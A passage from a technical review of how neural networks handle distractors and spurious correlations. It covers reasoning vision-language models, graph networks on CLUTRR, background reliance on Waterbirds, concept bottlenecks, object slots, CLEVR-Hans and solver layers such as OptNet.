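A link between length and error could arise because hard questions cause both. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, provide a clear case from Waterbirds. When the background matched the bird, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote 636 tokens on average and was right 93.6% of the time. When the background conflicted, it wrote 830 and was right 76.4% of the time. (So reasoning in words does not remove the reliance on background. Another model in the study fell from 93.2% to 56.7%.)

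Comparing several answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but an early mistake may still make an answer longer because the model keeps running into contradictions.

Having experimenters set the reasoning length is a better test, and the results are mixed. Claude Opus 4 did worse when Gema and colleagues told it to think more, which suggests that the extra reasoning lowered its accuracy, although a phrase like "think harder" may also hint that the question is difficult. DeepSeek R1's steep decline on the fruit question appeared only when the model chose its own reasoning length, so much of it may reflect attempts that had already gone wrong. Bae and colleagues found that telling vision-language models how many tokens to use made their reasoning substantially longer but barely changed their accuracy. But Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate with a high thinking budget than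 with a low one.

What the model writes may matter more than how much. Bae and colleagues took 4,050 photographs of single objects, such as a dog or a fish, and used an image generator to add one to four distracting objects. The distractors lowered accuracy, especially when they suggested another class, as a tyre next to a fish suggests a vehicle. They did not make the reasoning longer. Irrelevant sentences in the text of geometry problems did. As their number rose from one to four, the average length grew from 2,558 to 3,181 words, and 553 of the 623 extra words were in sentences that mentioned a distractor. (A stricter count, by phrase, puts the share at 41% instead of 89%.)

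Another language model then listed the visual details in each piece of reasoning about the photographs and marked whether each belonged to the target or to a distractor. Accuracy was above 97% when distractors accounted for under a fifth of the details, and near zero when they accounted for over half. This alone doesn't show that the details cause the answer, because a model that has already selected "vehicle" will naturally mention the tyre.

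To test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, Bae and colleagues let Qwen3-VL finish its reasoning and then made it answer immediately. As it wrote the answer, they blocked attention from the answer's tokens to selected details in the reasoning, in every layer and head. Accuracy rose when they blocked details about distractors and fell when they blocked details about the target. This result shows that the answer draws on the written reasoning, and it is the best causal evidence in any of these studies.

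The experiment is less conclusive than it seems. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the block stops only direct attention and that other tokens may already carry the same information. Their list of details also includes class names, so the block may just have hidden a conclusion the model had already written down. And because the experiment starts from finished reasoning, it cannot show why the distractor entered the reasoning or whether shorter reasoning would have kept it out.

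To help determine whether reasoning creates errors or elaborates on existing ones, researchers could cut the same piece of reasoning at several random points and ask the model for an answer at each. The reasoning created the error if the early answers are right and the later ones wrong, but only elaborated on a mistake if the early answers are already wrong. In a second experiment, they could insert either a sentence about a distractor or a neutral sentence of the same length into half-finished reasoning, then let the model continue. If only the distractor sentence lowered accuracy, keeping irrelevant facts out of the intermediate steps, which a structured format might do, would help more than limiting the length of those steps.

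## Does graph structure make a network ignore irrelevant facts?

Information in a graph network moves only along edges, so a disconnected distractor should not be able to influence the answer. A connected distractor can, so the network has to learn to ignore it. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) tested both cases with short stories about families.

### Stories with three kinds of extra facts

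Each CLUTRR story begins as a set of logical facts. A program generates a random family tree, picks two relatives, and uses rules such as "the child of a child is a grandchild" to work backward from their relation to a chain of facts that proves it. It then turns the facts into a story using passages that crowd workers wrote, joining short passages to make longer stories. The model has to name the relation between the two relatives, which the story never states. Trained people with unlimited time solved every story they tried, but Sinha and colleagues did not test them on stories with distractors.

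The needed facts form a path through the family tree, and the distractors form a second path. Suppose that Ann is Ben's mother, Ben is Cal's father, and the question is how Ann is related to Cal. (She is his grandmother.) CLUTRR has three kinds of distractor, which differ in where the second path meets the first:

- Supporting facts start and end on the needed path. "Ben has a daughter, Dora, and Dora is Cal's sister" offers a second, longer route from Ann to Cal and closes a loop between Ben, Dora and Cal.
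- Irrelevant facts touch the needed path at one end only, as a side branch. An example is "Ann has a brother, Ed".
- Disconnected facts don't touch it at all, as in "Hugo is Iris's uncle".

Supporting and irrelevant facts are both connected distractors. "Irrelevant facts" has this narrower meaning throughout the discussion of CLUTRR.

### The original results

Sinha and colleagues compared a graph attention network with six networks that read the story as text. In a graph attention network, attention determines how much information each node takes from each neighbour. Instead of the text, this network received the true family graph, with people as nodes and relations as edge labels. All seven networks were trained on stories with two or three needed facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "matching" means the training stories had the same kind of distractor as the test stories.

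| Test stories | Graph network, clean training | Graph network, matching training | Average of six text networks, clean training | Average of six text networks, matching training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 100 | – | 54.5 | – |
| Supporting facts | 24 | 98 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| Irrelevant facts | 51 | 93 | 58.8 | 47.8 |
| Disconnected facts | 80 | 96 | 46.2 | 43.8 |

A graph alone gave little protection from connected distractors. After training on clean stories, the graph network did worse than the average text network on stories with supporting or irrelevant facts. When the training stories contained distractors, only the graph network learned to handle them. These networks are small and old by today's standards.

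Some text networks were more accurate when the test stories had connected distractors. One scored 58% on clean stories and 76% on stories with supporting facts. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences revealed people's genders, which help distinguish answers such as "uncle" and "aunt".

They also write that the graph network has "no performance drop" with disconnected facts, although their table shows accuracy falling from 100% to 80%. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. They report the 80% as plus or minus 17 points and call such figures standard errors over ten runs. That is impossible, because a standard error of 17 points would imply a standard deviation of 54, and ten accuracies that average 80% cannot have one above about 42. If 17 is really the standard deviation, the standard error is about 5 points, and the drop is nearly four times as large.

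Training on one kind of distractor did not always help with another. After training on supporting facts, the graph network solved only 50% of stories with irrelevant facts. Sinha and colleagues explain that it had learned to attend to every path, which works only when all paths lead to the answer. Training on disconnected facts lowered its accuracy on clean stories to 75%.

### Why a loop or a side branch does harm

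In each round, a graph attention network replaces every person's vector with a mixture of their neighbours' vectors. Roughly,

new h_i = Σ_j α_ij · W[h_j, e_ij],

where j runs over the neighbours of person i, e_ij is the relation label, W is a learned matrix and the weights α_ij add up to one. After the last round, a classifier reads the vectors of the two people in the question.

A simplified version without the labels or the matrix shows how distractors affect this process. Each person weights all neighbours equally, and the process runs for two rounds. The table shows how much of Ann's original vector ends up in Cal's, and vice versa.

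| Story | Ann's share of Cal's vector | Cal's share of Ann's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Needed facts only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| With Dora (supporting) | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| With Ed (irrelevant) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| With Hugo and Iris (disconnected) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The loop does the most damage because it gives both Ben and Cal an extra neighbour. It also sends Ann's information to Cal by two routes of different lengths, so in later rounds Cal's vector mixes two versions of it. The side branch affects only Ann. This order matches the original results, where supporting facts did the most harm.

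A trained network could avoid the problem by giving Ed a low weight, but clean stories don't train it to do so. In those stories, the two people in the question are at the ends of the chain, so each has only one neighbour. Softmax gives a sole neighbour a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the network never has to learn which of Ann's neighbours to weight more heavily.

Disconnected facts leave Ann's and Cal's vectors unchanged, so the 20-point drop must have another cause. Most likely, the classifier also reads one vector for the whole story. *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (Li and Minervini, 2022) calculates this vector by averaging the vectors of all the people. If Sinha and colleagues did something similar, two fifths of the average would come from Hugo and Iris.

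### Was it the graph or the perfect reading?

The graph network received the true relations, while the text networks had to extract them from prose. The original comparison therefore mixes the advantage of graph structure with the advantage of being given the relations. Sinha and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate the two.

One experiment used only a fifth of the crowd-written passages, and used the same ones in training and testing, which made the reading much easier. The text networks were then competitive with the graph network on stories with more facts than the training stories had. However, this experiment had no distractors.

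The other experiment did include them, with simple fixed templates in place of the crowd workers' passages. Sinha and colleagues tested each network on twelve combinations of training and test stories. With the crowd-written passages, four of the text networks had averaged between 46% and 53%, and the graph network 82%. With templates, the same four averaged between 82% and 84%, while the graph network's scores stayed the same because its input had not changed. (The other two text networks, both based on BERT, averaged 58% and 60%.)

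The graph network kept a small lead when training and test stories had the same kind of distractor. It scored 98%, 93% and 96% in the three cases, while the best text network in each scored 97%, 89% and 91%. When the kind of distractor changed, the graph network could fall far behind. After training on stories with disconnected facts, it solved 56% of stories with irrelevant facts, while one of the text networks solved 87%.

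Most of the graph network's original lead therefore seems to come from being given the graph instead of having to read the text. A practical system would have to build the graph from text, and every relation it misread would become a wrong edge.

Faulty stories may also cause some of the text networks' errors. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a manual check found several CLUTRR stories with more than one possible answer. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) says that newer CLUTRR code only partly fixes a problem in the data.

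### The same relations in different networks

Li and Minervini gave every network they built the true relations, so differences in how well the networks extract relations from text cannot explain their results. They compared five graph networks with several sequence networks, which received the relations as a list of triples such as "Donald, father, Michael". Some of the sequence networks were recurrent, which means they read a list one item at a time and keep a running summary.

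The recurrent networks were much better than the graph networks at long stories. After training on stories with two to four facts, three common types of recurrent network scored between 87% and 92% on stories with ten facts, while the best graph network scored 62%. The graph networks did better when the stories included distractors. The table gives accuracy in per cent on stories with three needed facts.

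| Network | Distractors in training | No distractors | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention | None | 100 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 100 |
| Graph attention | Supporting | 96.9 | 96.8 | 76.7 | 91.4 |
| Graph attention | Irrelevant | 92.4 | 74.3 | 89.1 | 93.1 |
| Graph attention | Disconnected | 92.6 | 93.0 | 96.6 | 91.3 |
| Recurrent | None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurrent | Supporting | 7.8 | 96.3 | 22.5 | 13.0 |
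| Recurrent | Irrelevant | 11.3 | 10.0 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Recurrent | Disconnected | 15.4 | 20.4 | 97.3 | 89.9 |

(Each kind of training comes with its own test stories, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.)

The zero scores probably have the same cause as the success on long stories. In a clean story, a recurrent network can combine the first two relations, combine the result with the third, and continue to the end of the list. This works for a chain of any length as long as every fact belongs to it. An extra fact also goes into the calculation and almost always makes the answer wrong, just as treating every number in an arithmetic problem as part of the sum fails when one is irrelevant.

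Training on distractors did not teach the recurrent network a general way to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. After training on disconnected facts, it solved 97.3% of stories with irrelevant facts but only 15.4% of stories with none. It may have learned where in the list the needed facts usually appear. Li and Minervini also attribute the sequence networks' weakness to their sensitivity to order.

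The comparison is unfair to the recurrent networks in one respect, because they summarise the facts without access to the question, and a separate step encodes the two names in it. This does no harm in a clean story, where the question is always about the two ends of the chain. With distractors, the networks have to summarise the facts without the names needed to identify the relevant ones. The graph networks' classifier reads the vectors of the two people in the question directly. A recurrent network that read the question first might do much better, so the results don't show that the graph itself accounts for the whole gap.

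### One architecture, two very different results

The graph attention network trained on clean stories scored 24% on stories with supporting facts in Sinha and colleagues' 2019 study but 98.6% in Li and Minervini's 2022 study, even though the later study used the public CLUTRR data. The scoring differs slightly because Li and Minervini report three-fact stories separately, but a more likely reason is the choice of settings, such as vector sizes and the number of attention heads. Sinha and colleagues chose their settings for the long-story task, while Li and Minervini searched for settings separately for each kind of training story.

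A small change in how the settings were chosen greatly affected how much the network's score varied between runs. With supporting facts, the score had a standard deviation of 2 points over ten runs when the settings were chosen for the highest accuracy on held-out stories, and 22 points when they were chosen for the lowest error measure.

Other graph networks with clean training varied just as widely:

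| Graph network | No distractors | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention (GAT) | 100 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 100 |
| Attention-based (AGNN) | 100 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Graph convolutional (GCN) | 100 | 70.0 | 84.3 | 78.8 |
| Relational convolutional (RGCN) | 100 | 42.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Simplified convolutional (SGCN) | 98.7 | 35.9 | 100 | 100 |

All five networks were nearly perfect on clean stories, so clean accuracy did not predict which would fail. This resembles the stars and moons example, where several rules fitted the training images equally well. Here the graph rules out some bad solutions but still allows others, especially for loops. Most of these networks handled side branches and disconnected facts well without being trained on them, which is better evidence for the graph prior than the 2019 results were.

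The precise scores deserve some caution because a graph network receives neither names nor wording, so many different stories are identical to it. Graph attention scores 98.5% with irrelevant facts, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Nine perfect runs and one run at 85% would give those figures, and misclassifying a single pattern of relations could explain the one bad run.

### Learned provers and edge transformers

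Two other designs look better suited to ignoring distractors, although their CLUTRR experiments didn't test this. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the conditional theorem prover, which works backward from a possible answer. To check whether Ann is Cal's grandparent, it might use the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, then look for facts showing that Ann is the parent of one of Cal's parents. The prover learns both the rules and how to select which ones to try for each question.

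Relations and names are vectors, so a match has a score between 0 and 1. A proof scores as low as its worst match, and the highest-scoring proof decides the result. Suppose the proof through Ben matches both parts perfectly and scores 1. The fact that Ann has a brother, Ed, might match "parent" at 0.3, and the best match for "Ed is Cal's parent" might be 0.1. The proof through Ed then scores 0.1, so Ben's proof still decides the result. With the rules and vectors fixed, an extra fact can never lower the score of a correct proof, whereas in a graph attention network it can dilute the correct information. An extra fact can still cause an error if it gives a wrong answer a higher-scoring proof. On CLUTRR, the prover was trained on small family graphs and tested on larger ones, which does not test this advantage.

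Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, keep a vector for every pair of people instead of every person. To update the pair (i, j), the network considers each person l as a possible link between them:

update for (i, j) = Σ_l α_ilj · (V₁x_il ⊙ V₂x_lj).

Here x_il is the vector for the pair (i, l), V₁ and V₂ are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weight α_ilj comes from a softmax over all possible links, with scores that depend on both pairs.

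For Ann and Cal, the link through Ben has a stated relation on each side. The link through Ed has one between Ann and Ed but none between Ed and Cal, so an edge transformer can detect the dead end when it sets the weights. A graph attention network has less information at this point, because its first round updates Ann's vector using Ed's without any information about whether Ed leads to Cal. The loop through Dora is also less of a problem for an edge transformer, because once one layer has inferred that Ann is Dora's grandmother, the next can use Dora as a second route to the same answer. But the weights still come from softmax, so many extra people could dilute them as extra tokens do in a language model.

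Bergen and colleagues found that the edge transformer beat graph attention and two other transformers by wide margins on stories longer than those in training. They used only the version of CLUTRR without distractors, so the case for its robustness to distractors rests on its design rather than on test results. *Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical justification for the design's ability to generalise to new combinations of relations, but that is also different from ignoring distractors.

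The design also needs much more computation when a story has many irrelevant people. With n people, there are n² pairs and n³ combinations of a pair and a person who might link them. The story of Ann, Ben and Cal needs 27 combinations per layer, but adding 17 irrelevant people would raise that to 8,000.

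## In image recognition, does architecture reduce reliance on background and texture?

Image networks also differ in how early they can combine information from distant parts of a picture. In a convolutional network, each filter reads a small area, so the network combines information from distant parts only after many layers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, treats them as tokens and lets every patch attend to every other from the first layer. Neither design marks which pixels show the animal and which show the background, so either could still learn to use the background.

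Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, is a common test of whether image classifiers rely on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a network can classify most training pictures correctly from the scenery alone. The main score is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

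### Transformers against convolutional networks

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) compared three transformers with three convolutional networks. All six were pretrained to classify general photographs, then trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Parameters | After pretraining on 12.8 million pictures | After pretraining on 1.3 million |
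|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 86 million | 89.3 | 44.6 |
| Transformer, small | 22 million | 85.5 | 46.7 |
| Transformer, tiny | 6 million | 71.7 | 41.8 |
| Convolutional, R50x3 | 211 million | 80.5 | 60.3 |
| Convolutional, R101x1 | 43 million | 77.5 | 64.9 |
| Convolutional, R50x1 | 24 million | 75.1 | 63.5 |

The two larger transformers beat every convolutional network after the larger pretraining, but all three transformers did far worse than the convolutional networks after the smaller one. Pretraining made a bigger difference than architecture. It changed the base transformer's score by 45 points, while the best transformer and the best convolutional network were only 9 points apart. (The transformers with less pretraining also used different data augmentation, so the amount of data may not explain the whole change.)

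Ghosal and colleagues also pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both land and water and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same. The base transformer was consistent for 93.9% of pairs and the largest convolutional network for 92.9%. This gap is much smaller, but the measure averages over all birds and can obscure a weakness in one group.

The five larger networks classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions. A network can do that by memorising the exceptions, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives this as a reason why very large networks may be more prone to shortcuts. Yet size helped here, at least after the larger pretraining. Ghosal and colleagues think transformers generalise better from the exceptions. When the team removed 90% of the exceptions, a convolutional network's performance on the worst group fell to nearly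 random, while a small transformer's declined less.

They also credit global attention, because worst-group accuracy fell when they stopped patches from attending to distant ones. But they restricted attention only at test time, in a network trained with full attention, and almost any such change could lower accuracy. A fairer test would train a second transformer with local attention from the start.

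### The last layer matters more than the architecture

Transformers had almost no lead over a newer convolutional network. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained 78 models on Waterbirds. After large-scale pretraining, the convolutional network ConvNeXt Large reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 89.3% for Ghosal and colleagues' best transformer. Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers.

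Izmailov and colleagues then used last-layer retraining, which separates the features a network has learned to detect from how it uses them. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They discarded this layer, left the rest of the network unchanged, and fitted new weights on held-out pictures. These included equal numbers from all four groups, so the background no longer predicted the bird.

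With ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, this raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. So the network had learned to recognise the birds, but it failed because its last layer gave too much weight to the scenery. If r in r(g(x)) is the last layer, most of the error came from r.

Group-balanced training addresses the same problem by giving rare groups more weight throughout training. For all four groups to count equally, each of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land needs about 21 times the weight of an average picture. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. It reached 90.6% with ResNet-50, and retraining the last layer afterwards did not improve the result. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by learning a better last layer.

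After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy rose steadily with ordinary accuracy in both families of network. ConvNeXt Large scored highest, at 97.2%. But Waterbirds may be too easy a test of what networks learn about birds. A ResNet-50 whose features were never trained on Waterbirds scored 88.2% with a new last layer. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the larger pretraining collection includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Some of the benefit of pretraining in the earlier comparison may therefore come from learning to recognize birds better.

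### Cues planted on purpose

Two later studies added cues to the pictures. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) put a white 4 × 4 pixel square into small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, in a different place for each class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test pictures with the square and much worse on those without it. The gap was largest for transformers and smallest for convolutional networks.

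This cue favors convolutional networks because it is only a location, which their filters cannot easily use, as in the stars and moons example. But that prior doesn't fully explain the results, because fully connected networks and transformers both lack it, and the fully connected networks came second, ahead of the transformers.

The other study, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), trained small networks to identify four shapes, each covered in one of four textures. In training, the texture usually matched the shape. When the two conflicted at test time, a convolutional network identified the right shape 5.6% of the time and a small transformer 3.8%. On textured digits, where the texture had always matched the digit early in training, a small attention network did better than a convolutional one,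 scoring 48.0% against 3.2%.

The reliability of the texture in training had a more consistent effect. When the convolutional network first trained on shapes with random textures, its accuracy on conflicting pictures rose from 5.6% to 81.2%. But further training on reliable textures could quickly remove this benefit. In an experiment with photographs, networks first trained with chance-level textures scored 30.5% on conflicting pictures. After one pass through data with reliable textures, their accuracy fell to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero.

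The 2022 ranking therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Transformers did better than older convolutional networks after large-scale pretraining, but a newer convolutional network caught up. With planted cues, the best architecture depends on the cue, and Park and colleagues warn against ranking architectures from their results. The reasoning models that Bae and colleagues tested on Waterbirds still relied on the background, so large-scale pretraining hasn't removed that reliance.

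### Predicting named attributes first

A concept bottleneck model has a stronger prior. Its perception part g predicts attributes that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and r must compute the answer from those alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used 112 attributes to identify 200 bird species. They trained the two parts in three ways:

- In the independent version, g learns to predict the attributes and r learns from the true attributes.
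- In the sequential version, g trains first, and r then learns from g's predictions.
- In the joint version, both learn together by minimising L_Y + λ Σ_j L_Cj, where L_Y is the error on the species, L_Cj is the error on attribute j, and λ sets how much the attributes count.

To test whether models rely on the background, they gave each species its own kind of background in training, such as a forest path for one species of cuckoo. At test time they shuffled the backgrounds among the species. The table gives error rates in per cent. The first column is for separate models trained on the original photographs.

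| Model | Original photographs | Shuffled scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The bottleneck lowered the error on pictures with shuffled backgrounds by 13 to 15 points but raised it somewhat on ordinary pictures. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each attribute, so an attribute such as black wings appears against many backgrounds, and no single background predicts it well.

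However, a network that recognised the scene could still infer the species and all 112 attributes, because each species had its own kind of scene in training and all birds of a species had the same attribute labels. The bottleneck makes this shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it, which may be why nearly half the answers were still wrong. Koh and colleagues add that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

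Models that classify images through concepts can still rely on the background if some of those concepts describe it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) examines a linear model and a new design on Waterbirds, and both relied on background concepts. Retraining with only bird concepts raised worst-group performance by about 13 points in the linear model and by 6 to 10 points in the new design. Deleting the background weights without retraining was a poor substitute, since it raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 40 points but lowered it on waterbirds over water by 53.

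Concepts can also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose g gives "has wings" a probability of 0.99 for every landbird and 0.95 for every waterbird. Both values mean "yes", but r can read the bird's class from the difference. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

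where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is its probability. With equal numbers of both birds, "has wings: yes" leaves one bit of uncertainty and the probability removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows that concepts with no useful information about the answer can still give high accuracy in this way.

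Concept predictions can leak information even when they are accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for this by predicting the answer from only the concepts that should be least related to it. If the predicted concepts do better than the true concept labels would, they have leaked information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to r. Rounding removes the hidden detail in the probabilities, but it does not help if g predicts "webbed feet" because it has detected water.

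Leakage probably doesn't explain the errors with shuffled scenes. The independent bottleneck's r learned only from true attributes, so it couldn't learn a hidden code, yet the independent bottleneck had the same error as the joint version. More likely, g predicted the attributes incorrectly. Its error rate per attribute was 7.2%, compared with 3.4% in the model for ordinary photographs.

### Splitting the scene into objects

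Object-centric models divide a scene among object slots and need no named attributes. Many use slot attention, where the attention weights at each image location add up to one across the slots, so the slots compete for each part of the image.

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether slots help with new combinations of familiar properties. They used computer-generated scenes with three to six objects, kept 20% of the possible combinations of properties (such as shape, size and material) for testing, and asked questions about the scenes. The "medium" and "hard" training sets each contained about half as many combinations as the next-easier set. With fewer combinations, properties go together more often by accident, so the training data contain more spurious correlations.

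The experiment compared DINOv2, a strong pretrained image encoder, with a version that compresses its 256 patch vectors into 7 slots. A small or a larger transformer then answered the questions. These are accuracies in per cent on new combinations in CLEVRTex, one of the three kinds of scene.

| Training set | DINOv2, small transformer | Slots, small transformer | DINOv2, larger transformer | Slots, larger transformer |
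|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| Hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped the small transformer on all three training sets, but the larger one gained little or nothing. In the other two kinds of scene, the slot version of DINOv2 never led by more than 1.6 points. Grouping the patches into seven clusters with a simpler method lowered the larger transformer's accuracy by 9 to 33 points on CLEVRTex, so compression alone doesn't explain the gains. But the slot models also had an extra round of training on the scenes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slots.

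Even a model given the true properties of every object did much worse on new combinations when it was trained on less varied scenes. Perfect perception is therefore not enough if the later part of the model learns the wrong rule. Kapl and colleagues also tried unfamiliar backgrounds in one kind of scene and found very similar accuracy. A background that had predicted the answer in training would be a harder test than one that was only unfamiliar.

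### The right concepts and the wrong rule

CLEVR-Hans, which Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) introduced in *Right for the Right Concept*, does include such a misleading link. In its three-class version, the first class contains a large cylinder and a large cube, which is always grey in the training and validation pictures. The second contains a small metal cube and a small sphere, which is always metal in those pictures. In the test pictures, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be rubber. The third class has no misleading link.

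One neurosymbolic classifier uses a slot-based network to list each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and a second network predicts the class from that list. The first network had already learned these properties from a separate dataset without the misleading links, so its output was nearly correct. This is the opposite of a reasoning shortcut, in which the rules are right but the concepts are wrong.

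Stammer and colleagues also tried correcting the models' explanations. For each picture, a standard method estimates which properties influenced the prediction, and an extra term in the training loss penalises differences from the correct explanation. A program rather than people supplied the true class rules as feedback. The convolutional network received outlines of the relevant objects instead of rules. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

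| Model | Three classes, validation | Three classes, test | Seven classes, validation | Seven classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Convolutional, corrected | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Neurosymbolic | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Neurosymbolic, corrected | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

Without correction, the neurosymbolic model lost 17 points between validation and test in the three-class version, while the convolutional network lost 29. The neurosymbolic model may have lost less partly because its earlier training included property labels, which the convolutional network never had. Outlines barely helped the convolutional network in this version, because the grey cube is a relevant object and an outline cannot show that the cube's colour is irrelevant.

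A list of properties allows that kind of correction. Stammer and colleagues tried telling the model only that grey should never influence its prediction. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the three classes count equally, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Telling the model what to ignore was therefore much less effective than telling it the correct rules, although those rules also gave it most of what it was supposed to learn.

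### What each method needs to know

The gains in this table come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | Information it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The background of every training picture | Waterbirds worst group: 68.8% to 90.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | The background of each picture in a smaller, held-out set | Waterbirds worst group: 68.8% to 91.1% |
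| Concept bottleneck | Attribute labels for the training pictures, and a choice of attributes that leaves out the background | Error with shuffled scenes: 62.7% to 48.2% |
| Object slots | Nothing about the cue | New combinations: from 3.5 points worse to 12.3 points better than DINOv2 |
| Corrected explanations | Property labels and the true class rules | CLEVR-Hans, three classes: 81.7% to 91.3% |

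On Waterbirds, the methods that need less compute are hard to beat. Last-layer retraining gained 22 points by refitting a single layer, compared with 6 to 13 points from removing the background concepts, though the starting models differed. On chest X-rays, however, Izmailov and colleagues found that last-layer retraining often brought little improvement. On satellite pictures, the highest accuracy they reached in the worst-performing region was only 50.6%, though this beat earlier results.

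Both of the less demanding methods also need counterexamples. Reweighting cannot balance a group that has no pictures, and the first class in the CLEVR-Hans training set contains no large cube of another colour. Koh and colleagues' training pictures also contain no exceptions to the link between class and scene. In such cases, someone has to collect new pictures or tell the model in another way which features are irrelevant.

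Named concepts make it fairly easy for people to tell which of a model's features describe the object and which describe the background. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) tests this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. The model finds and names its own concepts, then uses only five to predict each class. People read the ten names and mark which describe a bird, so they need neither counterexamples nor a background label for every picture. They do have to trust the names, which calls for caution because a concept can carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem known as leakage.

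## Does a solver inside the network stop it learning the wrong correlation?

On CLEVR-Hans, the neurosymbolic classifier described the objects almost perfectly but still failed on many test pictures, because r, the network that turned descriptions into classes, had learned a misleading correlation. A solver that already has the correct rules prevents this because it leaves r nothing to learn. But g, the network that produces the descriptions, still learns from the final answers, so it can learn a misleading correlation instead. Whether it does depends on its input and on how the training signal reaches it through the solver.

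### Getting a training signal through a solver

Ordinary training works backward from the error to calculate a gradient for each value inside the network. The gradient is how fast the error would change if that value changed slightly. Training uses these gradients to adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. This fails when a solver accepts only whole digits or true-or-false values. If g assigns a 60% probability to a digit being a 6, lowering it to 59% doesn't change the digit that the solver receives, so the answer stays the same and the gradient is zero.

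A solver can go inside a network without being differentiable (having useful gradients of its own). *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists the opposite belief among the common misconceptions about the field. Only g needs gradients, and there are several ways to obtain them.

OptNet, which Amos and Kolter introduced in 2017, avoids the jumps by working with continuous quantities. It solves a quadratic program, which means minimising a quadratic expression within linear limits. A one-variable example is to find the z that minimises

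z² − xz, subject to z ≤ 4,

where x comes from g. At the best z, two conditions hold:

2z − x + μ = 0 and μ(z − 4) = 0.

Here μ is positive when the limit holds z back and zero otherwise. If x = 6, then z = 3, the limit has no effect, and the first condition becomes z = x/2. Raising x slightly raises z by half as much, so if the right answer is 3.5, training will raise x. If x = 10, z would be 5 without the limit, but the limit keeps it at 4. A small change in x doesn't change z, so g gets no training signal from this example.

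The limit gets a signal in that case, because raising it would raise z by the same amount, so a layer of this kind can also learn its constraints from data. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023) reports that OptNet solved Sudoku without built-in rules, but only on 4 × 4 grids, because it needs too much computation for larger ones.

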